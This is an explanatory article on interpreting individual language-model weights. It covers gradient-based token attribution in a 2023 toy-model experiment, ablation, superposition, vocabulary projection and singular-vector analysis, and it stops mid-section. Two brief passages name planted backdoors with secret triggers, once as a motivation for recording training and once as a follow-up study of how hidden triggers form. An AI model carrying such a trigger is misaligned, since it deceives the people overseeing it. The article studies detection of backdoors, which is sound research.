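# Interpreting what a model weight encodes from the tokens associated with it

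## What it means to say that a weight encodes a theme

Language models are programs that predict text. Their behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically and nobody labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. One way to guess what a particular weight does is to collect words associated with it and see whether they share a theme.

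In 2023 a group of researchers trained a small three-layer model on Wikipedia articles and recorded how each training passage changed the weights. For one weight, they picked out four words that were unusually common in the passages behind its large changes: "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer". All four fit sport (Roger Federer is a former tennis champion, and tennis's major tournaments are called grand slams), so the researchers suspected that sports text had moved this weight. Their hypothesis is about the weight's history, so different evidence is needed to say "this weight encodes sport", which sounds like a claim about what the weight does now.

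### Where one weight sits

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the 2023 model, every token was a whole lowercase word. Larger models use both words and fragments. For example, OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, has a token for "school" and another for "chool". A token cluster is a set of tokens that someone has linked to a weight and that seem to share a theme. Its label is the short description someone gives it, such as "sports terms".

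At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Part of each layer, the attention part, moves information between positions. The rest is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. The sports weight belongs to the MLP of the third layer. An MLP is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and *Emergent Specialization* (2025) gives the usual formula:

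$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, the $b$ terms are constants that the model also learns, and $\phi$ acts on each number separately. (The simplest common choice for $\phi$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The numbers that come out of $\phi$ are the activations of the layer's hidden units, or neurons. Written out for neuron $i$, the activation is

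$$h_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{\text{in}}[i,j]\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

So the weight $W_{\text{in}}[i,j]$ carries input coordinate $j$ to hidden unit $i$. PyTorch, the software library behind the 2023 experiment, stores matrices in this order, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The sports weight has index 3278 in a 200-by-200 matrix, which puts it in row 16 and column 78, counting from zero. It carries coordinate 78 of the residual stream to neuron 16, and 199 other weights feed the same neuron. (The researchers later pooled the weights in column 78 and called the pool a neuron. In this matrix a column holds the weights that read one input coordinate, so the pool is not a neuron in the sense used here.)

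Neuron $i$ multiplies column $i$ of the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, by its activation, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. A weight in the first matrix therefore has no output tokens of its own. It can only make its neuron's activation larger or smaller, and the neuron then adds more or less of the same vector, whichever of its 200 input weights caused the change. With ReLU, the weight has no effect at a position where the sum is below zero both with and without it.

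Two weights of the same neuron can differ in when they matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined a neuron that was active mainly on numbers and had nine nonzero input weights. An automated procedure described each weight separately. According to these descriptions, the weights mattered for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

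### How training moves a weight, and how ablation removes it

During training the model predicts each next token in a passage and incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the penalty is about 1.39, and at one half it is about 0.69. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. The gradient tells, for every weight, how fast the cross-entropy would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step the other way:

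$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This change is the update. The loss for a passage averages over all its positions, so a passage about a tennis final pushes on a weight through its commas, dates and scores as well as through "federer".

Ablation is an experiment on the trained model. The researcher sets the weight (or a whole neuron) to zero, runs the model on some text and compares its predictions with the intact model's. They can measure the difference by the change in cross-entropy, which shows whether the predictions got worse, or by the KL divergence, which shows how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, regardless of whether either is right.

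### Three claims behind one list of tokens

Someone who presents the four sports words as evidence about a weight could be making any of three claims. The *training claim* is that these tokens were in the data that moved the weight. The *input claim* is that the weight matters when these tokens are in the model's input. The *output claim* is that the weight makes these tokens more or less likely to come next. The 2023 list came from training passages, so it directly supports the training claim, but it only gives a reason to test the other two.

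The input and output claims can differ, because a neuron can respond to certain tokens and also lower the scores of those same tokens in the prediction. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the OPT models for neurons that switch on for only a handful of tokens. One of them, in the tenth layer of the largest model, responded to "school" and its variants ("School", "schools", "schooling"). To find its effect on the prediction, they multiplied the neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix, an operation called vocabulary projection. The neuron raised the scores of tokens such as "district", "girl" and "boy", and lowered those of "school" and its variants the most. Over 80% of the neurons that responded to only a handful of tokens had output vectors pointing away from those tokens.

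This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the token the model has just read and has to end up representing the next one, and after "school" the next token is much more likely to be "district" than "school" again. But "a neuron about school" would be a poor summary of what the neuron does. A list made from training passages would probably be even less informative, since articles about schools contain all of these words and the list wouldn't show which ones trigger the neuron and which ones are its outputs.

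The evidence for the three claims differed for another neuron in the 2023 model. The word "war" stood out in the training passages that had moved the neuron's weights, so the training claim held. The neuron's activations on "war" looked much like its activations on other common words, which gave the input claim no support. When the researchers ablated the neuron, the model's prediction changed from some other token to "war" in many places. The neuron had therefore been keeping "war" from being the top prediction there, either by suppressing "war" or by promoting the rival token; the changed prediction doesn't show which. Reading the training list as "this neuron makes the model say war" would have gotten the direction of the effect wrong in those places.

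Even a correct claim about a neuron's output can be misread. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that lower the probability of a whole class of tokens, such as years. These neurons were active far more often when the next token was a year. The paper proposes that the model combines several imperfect neurons, some raising the probability of a year and some lowering it, to get a better estimate than any one of them would give.

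The relation between a neuron's input and output also varies by layer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons add more of the direction they detect, some remove it, and others write an unrelated direction. A neuron can also write something related but different, as when it detects Ireland and writes Dublin. Neurons that strengthen their input dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended towards removal. A list of input tokens is therefore a particularly bad guide to output in the late layers, where the 2023 researchers found nearly all the neurons they could link to tokens.

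None of the three claims, even if true, explains how the computation works, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say explicitly. For example, one of their weights matters when the current token is `import` or `from`, two Python keywords. This explains when the weight matters, but not what it contributes to predicting the word after `import`.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Often there is no single theme to find, although the examples so far have assumed one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. A short token list for this neuron could appear to show one clear theme if the selection happened to favour one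 of the four, while a long list would look like a jumble.

The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting features share dimensions.

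*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example that stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, a negative $h$ means that the second is, and ReLU can recover each of them. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is zero. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error over both features is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing "absent" for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. For features that occur one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing has the larger error when features are present more than half the time.

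Elhage's group saw the same trade-off when they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important features when the features were usually present. When they were rare, it represented additional features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them.

For a single weight this is bad news, and the algebra is short. Suppose the residual stream is a sum of features, each with strength $f_k$ and direction $d_k$. Then what the weight passes to its neuron is

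$$W_{\text{in}}[i,j]\,x_j = W_{\text{in}}[i,j]\sum_k f_k\, d_k[j]$$

Every active feature whose direction has a nonzero $j$-th coordinate goes through the same weight. Sport may well be one of these features, but the weight isn't limited to sport by the formula. Input coordinates are also less likely than neurons to have individual meanings. Voita and colleagues note that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to align with neurons, and that the residual stream has no such step. Elhage and colleagues similarly point out that transforming a word-embedding space and undoing the transformation in the weights that follow gives a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates. Much the same is true of the residual stream, apart from rescaling steps. Two models could therefore behave identically but have different values for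 the weight at row 16, column 78.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features can have directions at right angles and still both show up in every neuron if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons. The training objective may also favour polysemantic neurons, even when nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for a cross-entropy of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the cross-entropy falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

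A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may look polysemantic only because it tracks the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that shared word forms account for most of the overlap that standard measures attribute to superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

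A single weight is more likely to encode a theme if training forces most weights to be exactly zero. In such a weight-sparse model, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading a concept widely, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), although the zeros also make the model somewhat less capable.

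Comparing the two kinds fairly requires held-out text, which is text not used to form or choose the interpretation. Given enough attempts, a person or a program can find a description that fits almost any sample, including its accidents. A description that captures something about the weight should also fit new text from the same source. By a strict version of this test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe roughly 10 to 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, and between 0.4% and 1.5% in two dense ones. The sports weight came from a dense model.

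## Collecting tokens from the updates that trained a weight

The four sports words come from *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a 2023 post subtitled "Early experiments on toy language models". Interpretability researchers usually study a finished model, but these experiments recorded every step of training to see whether what a weight does could be traced back to the text that had changed it. Part of the motivation was safety. Someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger) that no efficient test of the finished model will detect, but a record of training might still show how it got there. The post describes the work as essentially a first attempt.

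Their three-layer model had 12.2 million weights and a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. The researchers took the Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 collection and cut them into passages of 35 tokens. They trained the model for five epochs, or passes through the data, each with 2,928 steps and a batch of 20 passages per step. (The post gives the number of passages as 128,000, but 2,928 batches of 20 make 58,560.) They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the update rule given earlier to one batch at a time.

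### One update for each passage

At first the researchers recorded one update per batch, compared it with all the text in the batch, and saw no relationship between the two. This isn't surprising, because a batch contains 20 unrelated passages and 700 predictions. If a passage about tennis causes most of a weight's change, the other 19 passages still get equal credit for it.

So they split each update into 20 parts, one for each passage:

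$$\Delta w_t = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \Delta w_{t,j}, \qquad \Delta w_{t,j} = -\frac{\alpha}{20 \cdot 35}\sum_{k=1}^{35} \frac{\partial \ell_{t,j,k}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell_{t,j,k}$ is the penalty for the $k$-th prediction in passage $j$ of step $t$. With SGD this split is exact. The update is the gradient times a constant, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the 20 parts add up to the step that the model took. (The researchers also capped the length of the gradient. If they capped it for the batch as a whole, which is the usual practice, the cap shrank all 20 parts by the same factor.)

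Each row of the record lists an epoch, a batch, a passage, a weight and the change to that weight. In one row, for example, a passage containing the words "had few followers however, he had important" changed a weight by 0.0226.

Computing the parts separately is slow. *Recording gradients for each datum in a batch*, a question on PyTorch's forum that probably comes from the same project, describes calculating a separate gradient for every token and then adding up the results for each passage. This worked for a three-layer model. On a larger one, with batches of 100 passages of 512 tokens each, a single step would have taken about 25 minutes and the whole run more than two years.

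The method also needs a lot of storage. The record for the small model took up 882 GB. The researchers estimated that a record for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up 490 exabytes (490 million terabytes) before any compression.

To save space, the researchers left the input embedding and the output matrix out of the 882 GB record. These matrices hold a separate set of numbers for every word in the vocabulary, so the record has nothing on the weights that belong to a single word by design, such as the 200 numbers that represent "federer" at the input. Multiplying vocabulary by width gives about 5.6 million weights for each matrix, and the two together make up more than nine tenths of the model. The researchers put their size at 784 million weights, the square of the vocabulary, which can't be right for a model with 12.2 million.

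### From large updates to a list of words

Nearly every passage changes nearly every weight a little, so the researchers needed a cut-off. In each training step they kept only the 1,000 largest changes by absolute value, which they estimate is about 0.13% of the weights. The sample for a weight consists of all the passages whose change to that weight was kept. A passage counts once for each epoch in which its change was kept.

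Next they compared the words in the sample with the words in the full training text. Relative frequency is the ratio of a word's share of the sample to its share of the training text:

$$r(\text{word}) = \frac{\text{share of the weight's sample}}{\text{share of the full training text}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the word is as common in the sample as anywhere else. The post shows what three ways of ranking the words gave for weight 3278 of `layers.2.linear1`, the first MLP matrix in the third layer:

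| Ranking | Word | Count in sample | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relative frequency | gy | 3 | 31.1 |
| | krist | 4 | 27.7 |
| | lancet | 4 | 27.7 |
| | bunder | 3 | 24.9 |
| By count | the | 5,140 | 0.995 |
| | , | 4,064 | 1.002 |
| | . | 3,317 | 1.006 |
| | of | 2,179 | 0.968 |
| By the final rule | slam | 24 | 10.2 |
| | finals | 23 | 7.2 |
| | scoring | 22 | 6.6 |
| | federer | 48 | 6.1 |

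Ranking words by relative frequency alone favours very rare ones. "Gy" makes up about one in a million tokens of the training text, so three occurrences in the sample are enough to give it a ratio of 31. Ranking by count alone favours words that are common everywhere, such as "the", which ranks first although it is no more common in the sample than in the rest of Wikipedia.

The researchers tried several ways of combining the two measures. They took logarithms of both, computed how far each word lay from the average on both at once, and measured how much the KL divergence between the sample and the training text changed when they removed a word. Each attempt returned either rare words or the most common ones. What finally worked was a rule with three steps:

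1. Keep the words that occur at least 20 times in the sample.
2. Of these, keep the 100 with the highest relative frequency.
3. Of these, keep the 3 with the highest count.

The researchers chose these numbers to suit the data, after the other rankings had failed to give readable lists. This weakens the evidence for the sports theme, since the output makes sense partly because they selected a rule that made it do so.

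The published table also doesn't follow from the published rule. It has four words where the rule keeps three, but the counts are a bigger problem. If at least 100 words passed the first step, "scoring", with a count of 22, could be in the top four only if none of the 96 words outside the table occurred more than 22 times, which is very unlikely in a sample this large. If fewer than 100 passed, the second step removed nothing and "the" would have come first. The four words look more like the ones with the highest relative frequencies among words with a count of at least 20, and the table lists them in that order.

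The sample size also varies. Dividing a word's count by its share of the sample gives about 81,000 tokens (2,320 passages) for the first two rankings and about 43,000 (1,229 passages) for the last. The caption of the last table also gives the index as 3728 instead of 3278. The lists may come from different runs or cut-offs, so it's uncertain whether the sports words found with the final rule came from the same sample as "gy" and "the".

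Whether 22 or 48 occurrences are surprising depends partly on how many articles they come from, since one article about Federer can supply many passages and each passage can count up to five times.

### From one weight to a "neuron"

Within a matrix, many of the weights with large updates had the same index modulo 200, which means they were in the same column. The researchers concluded that these weights belonged to the same neuron, and from then on they pooled the passages for each column. The sports weight, in column 78, became part of "neuron 78". The words they report for this pool are "season", "league", "game" and "final", which are also sports words but include none of the original four.

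As noted earlier, this pool is probably not a neuron, but a column of the second MLP matrix does belong to one. In PyTorch's code for a transformer layer, `linear1` leads from the residual stream to the hidden units and `linear2` leads back, so rows and columns swap roles:

| Matrix | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|
| `linear1` | input weights of one neuron | weights that read one residual-stream coordinate |
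| `linear2` | weights that write to one residual-stream coordinate | output weights of one neuron |

The names in the 2023 record match this code. The training settings also nearly match those in PyTorch's tutorial *Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling with nn.Transformer and TorchText*, including the 35-token passages, the width of 200 and the unusually high learning rate of 5.0, so the researchers probably built on it. Both MLP matrices in their model are 200 by 200, so they could not have noticed a mix-up from the shapes.

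On this reading, the 200 weights of the "sports neuron" feed 200 different neurons. The neuron that "war" stood out for is a real neuron, because it comes from a column of `linear2`. The grouping occurs because the gradient of a weight in `linear1` contains the value of the coordinate that the weight multiplies, so a passage in which that value is unusually large tends to change the weights throughout the column.

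The same confusion may affect the follow-up tests. The researchers list average activations as low as −12.97 for units of `linear1`. Neither ReLU nor GELU, the two functions that PyTorch's layer offers by name, can return a value that low, so these are probably the outputs of the matrix before the nonlinear function. Output 78 of `linear1` belongs to row 78, though, and output 96 of `linear2` is a coordinate of the residual stream. If the researchers recorded activations this way for both matrices, they compared the word lists with activations from different units, and the unremarkable activations on "war" are weak evidence about the "war" neuron. The post also doesn't specify whether switching off "neuron 78" in the ablations meant zeroing column 78 or row 78.

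### How much of the model the method reached

The researchers report that 46 neurons had passages attributed to them (the appendix lists 45) and that 23 of these showed some link to particular words. They give this as 1.92% of the model's MLP neurons, which is 23 out of 1,200, counting every column of both matrices in all three layers. By the definition used here, the model has 600 neurons. Six of the 23 successes are columns of `linear1` and 17 are columns of `linear2`, so by this definition the method linked only the latter 17 neurons, or 2.8%, to words.

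Few of the 23 have a theme like sport. Several of the links that the researchers call clear or somewhat clear are to a single common word, such as "are", "been", "her" or "not". One neuron is linked to "song", "film" and "episode", which look like a cluster, but another is linked to "song", "united", "character" and "most", which have no obvious theme. The researchers grade the link between column 78 and sport as weak.

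All 23 are in the third layer. Three columns from the first layer had passages attributed to them but no clear link to any word, and the second layer doesn't appear in the list. The researchers suggest that early neurons build features for later layers to use, which would make them harder to connect with individual words.

The cut-off may be part of the reason too. It applies to a single ranking of changes from the whole model, so a layer with larger gradients can fill most of the 1,000 places even if its weights are no easier to interpret. In a footnote, the researchers mention two alternatives: adjusting for the typical size of changes in each neuron, or looking for changes that are large relative to the weight's own history.

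The method also failed on attention weights, whose behaviour the researchers couldn't connect with the training text. One explanation they consider is that attention works on relationships between tokens, which a list of single words can't capture. They propose starting from a known behaviour instead. For example, someone could select all the passages with a closing parenthesis and look for the attention weights that these passages changed.

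Robert Krzyzanowski, who lists the 2023 post among his own results, applied for funding in Manifund's *scaling training process transparency* for 50 to 60 further training runs to study how attention mechanisms form. He also mentioned unpublished results on matching parentheses. He later reported an engineering bottleneck in scaling the method. In 2024 he wrote that he would use the money for a related project on how hidden triggers form in larger models during fine-tuning.

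### What the size of a change leaves out

Ranking by absolute size discards the direction of each change. Suppose one tennis passage raises a weight by 0.02 and another later lowers it by 0.02. Both passages enter the sample and add to the count for "federer", although their changes cancel out. The sample can therefore contain a cluster of sports words even if sports text had no lasting effect on the weight.

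The opposite error is also possible. The final value of a weight is its starting value plus all of its changes:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_0 + \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \Delta w_{t,j}$$

If 500 passages on some subject each raise the weight by 0.0001, they raise it by 0.05 in total, yet perhaps none of these changes is large enough to be selected. The researchers describe a version of this problem. A feature spread evenly over many neurons could develop through small changes everywhere, and a search for unusually large changes would miss it.

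Part of this is easy to fix, because the record includes the sign of every change. For each word, one could add up the signed changes from all the passages that contain it, without any cut-off. The sum would show whether text with that word had, on balance, raised or lowered the weight. But each change would still come from a whole passage, so a word that appears in almost every passage would be credited with almost every change.

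### Why Adam changes the ranking

Most language models today learn with Adam or its variant AdamW. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, give the update as

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first line keeps a running average of the gradient, and the second does the same for its square. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

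Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ changes which weights move most. Suppose weight A usually has gradients of about 1 in either direction and now gets a gradient of 2, while weight B usually has gradients of about 0.001 and now gets 0.01. Under SGD, A moves 200 times as far as B. Under Adam, if the earlier gradients of each weight have averaged out to zero, B moves almost five times as far as A, because B's gradient is ten times its usual size while A's is only double.

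A list of the 1,000 largest changes under Adam would therefore favour weights that received a gradient unusually large for them, somewhat like the adjustment in the 2023 footnote. It might include more weights from the early layers. The passages in a weight's sample could also change, since the same gradient produces a smaller change if it follows a run of large gradients.

Adam also makes it harder to tell which passage caused a change. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the weighting in $m_t$, and earlier batches supply the rest. A passage about tennis therefore keeps moving the weight for many steps after the model has read it, while the batches contain other text. Because $v_t$ depends on the square of the combined gradient, the update is also no longer a sum of separate contributions from each passage.

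Two groups have measured how much this matters, but they measured a training example's effect on the model's predictions rather than on a single weight. Ding's group trained the same architecture on the same data with SGD and with Adam, and estimated each example's contribution by retraining on random subsets. The correlation between the two sets of contributions was only 0.06. Methods that assume SGD also gave poor estimates of the true contributions under Adam, although the paper reports two very different correlations for this, 0.11 and 0.74.

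In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test. They left one example out of one training step, continued training as before, and measured how the model's loss on other text changed. They compared these changes with the predictions of two formulas. For GPT-2 further trained on WikiText-2, the corpus used in the 2023 experiment, predictions from the formula that assumes SGD had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.48 with the measured changes, depending on the learning rate. The other formula, which tracks AdamW's running averages, reached 0.73 to 0.84.

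Each passage still has its own gradient under Adam, so anyone repeating the 2023 experiment with that optimizer would do better to record these gradients and work out each one's effect on the weight afterwards.

### What later methods record

Recording gradients has become much cheaper. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, collects them during the ordinary gradient calculation, without a separate calculation for each token. For each passage, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products, with one factor from the input to the matrix and one from the error at its output. For the sports weight, this is

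$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{\text{in}}[16,78]} = \sum_{k} \delta_{k,16}\; x_{k,78}$$

where $x_{k,78}$ is the input coordinate at position $k$ and $\delta_{k,16}$ is the gradient of the passage's loss with respect to the total input of neuron 16 there. Training computes both factors anyway and normally discards them. When Nautival compared the gradients from this method with gradients computed for one example at a time, they pointed in exactly the same direction. On Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, the recording added 2.6% to the time for fine-tuning, and on a model of 6.9 billion it added 11.3%. The fine-tuning in these tests changed only small matrices added to the model, so they don't show the cost of recording a full training run.

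To save space, Traceprop compresses the gradients by multiplying them with small random matrices. The compressed gradients still show roughly how similar two passages' gradients are, which is enough to find the training examples behind a prediction. But they can't be used to make a token list, because the compression mixes all the weights together, making it impossible to tell what happened to weight 3278.

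Compression would be unnecessary for a few weights chosen in advance. Each weight would need only one number per passage, or 292,800 numbers over the whole 2023 run, which is a little over a megabyte. But the weights would have to be chosen before training. The 2023 researchers didn't know which weights would turn out to be interesting, so they recorded everything in the MLP and attention matrices.

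Another approach is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in training and compute gradients from them later. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at each checkpoint, scales the product by the learning rate, and adds up the results across checkpoints. LESS adapts this to fine-tuning on questions and answers, and compares only the directions of the gradients so that long answers don't dominate the ranking because of their gradients' size.

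A researcher could also use checkpoints to study a single weight, computing at each checkpoint how strongly every passage would push on it. They could choose the weight after training and wouldn't need hundreds of gigabytes of records. But the result would cover only a handful of moments, and would miss a change that happened and reversed between two checkpoints.

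## Collecting tokens from the trained model

Someone who has only the finished model, with no record of its training, can also make token lists, and these lists are relevant to the input and output claims. The method that takes the least compute doesn't require running the model on any text.

### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection, which revealed the outputs of the "school" neuron, multiplies a neuron's output vector (column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$) by the output matrix:

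$$r_i = U\,W_{\text{out}}[:,i], \qquad r_i[t] = \sum_j U[t,j]\,W_{\text{out}}[j,i]$$

Here $U$ is the output matrix, with one row for each token $t$. Sorting the vocabulary by $r_i[t]$ gives the neuron's output list, with the tokens it promotes at the top and the ones it suppresses at the bottom.

Suppose a model has only two residual-stream coordinates and four tokens, and a neuron's output vector is (0.5, 0.1). The score of "goal" is then 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. The last column shows what happens if all four tokens start out equally likely, at 25% each, and the neuron's activation is 2:

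| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (2, 1) | 1.1 | 65.7% |
| match | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 24.2% |
| the | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 8.9% |
| army | (−2, 1) | −0.9 | 1.2% |

The probabilities have to add up to one and depend only on the differences between scores. "Match" becomes slightly less likely despite its positive score because "goal" gains much more.

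The bottom of the list also matters because a negative activation reverses the list's order, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom. In many newer models, activations can be strongly negative because each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the values it computes from them.

The same can be done for a neuron's input vector, which is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$. This time the other factor is the embedding matrix $E$, which holds the vector that each token starts out with:

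$$k_i[t] = \sum_j W_{\text{in}}[i,j]\,E[t,j]$$

A token's input score is what the neuron would receive if the residual stream held only that token's embedding. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If the toy model does too, and the neuron's input vector is (1, −1), the input scores are 1 for "goal", 0 for "match", −1 for "the" and −3 for "army".

### Why a single weight has no list of its own

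The output matrix multiplies a vector, so it can't turn a single weight into a list of tokens. The closest alternative for the sports weight is to rank tokens by its contribution to neuron 16's input score, which for token $t$ is $W_{\text{in}}[16,78]\,E[t,78]$. But the weight multiplies every token's entry by the same number, so it either preserves the order of the tokens or, if it is negative, reverses it. All 200 weights that read coordinate 78 therefore have the same input list, forwards or backwards.

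On the output side, the only token list is neuron 16's, since the weight acts through that neuron. Weights in the second matrix have the same limitation. $W_{\text{out}}[j,i]$ contributes $U[t,j]\,W_{\text{out}}[j,i]$ to the score of token $t$, which again ranks the tokens by coordinate $j$ alone.

Projection could therefore link neuron 16 or coordinate 78 to sport, but not the weight between them. If both of their token lists were full of sports words and the weight was large, we could reasonably suspect that the weight encodes something about sport. A large weight between a sports neuron and a coordinate with a list of unrelated tokens would be much harder to interpret.

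### What people found in the lists

The idea developed from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which compares an MLP to a lookup table. The paper proposes that each neuron's input vector (the "key") captures a pattern in the text, and that its output vector (the "value") represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) checked whether people could make sense of the output lists. They took ten random neurons from every layer of GPT-2 and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for each neuron and described any pattern shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top of its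 list.

In GPT-2, the students found patterns among 37% of the top tokens. They also found patterns among 16% of the tokens for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so a fair part of the 37% could be people seeing patterns in noise. The gap was proportionally wider for patterns of meaning (as opposed to grammar), which covered 24.9% of tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors. The task took 8.5 minutes per neuron, and the researchers think that the students missed patterns because many tokens were word fragments or rare words.

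They also projected the combined output of all the neurons in a layer. After they excluded patterns of punctuation and very common words, only 11.8% of the tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern, a smaller share than for random vectors. Adding up the outputs of thousands of neurons evidently obscures the themes that some of them have individually.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended projection to input vectors and the attention matrices. In their examples of MLP neurons, the input and output lists share a subject, such as months or organs. But they drew these examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose top 100 input and output tokens overlapped by at least 15%.

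One of their experiments connects projection with training. They fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the difference. The lists often contained words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". So projection can show what a period of training added to a vector, without any record of the individual updates. Curiously, it worked for neurons' input vectors and not for their output vectors. (Others have projected the gradients themselves.)

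### Singular vectors of a weight matrix

Most neurons' lists don't have an obvious theme. One response is to keep the projection but change what goes into it. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $v_k$ is a pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, $u_k$ is the vector the layer writes in response, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the response. Each $u_k$ has as many entries as the residual stream, so $U u_k$ gives a token list. The minus signs in $(-u_k)(-v_k)^{\top}$ cancel, so the decomposition doesn't determine which end of this list is the top.

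In 2022, two researchers made such lists for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They spent about six hours labelling 960 directions from the first MLP matrices by hand, and counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. Most directions in the later layers were interpretable, but most in the first five or so weren't. The strongest direction in a matrix usually had no theme, and its tokens were either very common or very rare. The researchers found no themes in random matrices.

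One objection from readers was that the decomposition isn't unique if two singular values are equal. Suppose $u_1$ is about sport and $u_2$ is about war. Then $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, paired with the matching combinations of $v_1$ and $v_2$, describe the same matrix, and the first appears to be about both subjects. When the values are merely close, a little noise in the weights can cause the same mixing. The researchers replied that the values in their matrices were spaced far enough apart to prevent this.

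A second objection is that the decomposition returns at most as many directions as the matrix has dimensions, all at right angles to each other, while a model that uses superposition has more features than that. Another reader pointed out that decomposing a table of which words occur in which documents also produces readable topics. A themed list may therefore reflect which words occur together in text, and needn't mean that the model does anything sophisticated with the theme.

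*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the decomposition to the output matrix itself. This gives the main directions along which a model can choose between tokens, but it can't attribute them to any neuron.

### Neurons as mixtures of topics

A jumbled list might also contain several themes at once. Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, tried to separate them with a tool from topic modelling, the study of which words belong together in a collection of documents. They scored pairs of words by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

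$$\mathrm{npmi}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

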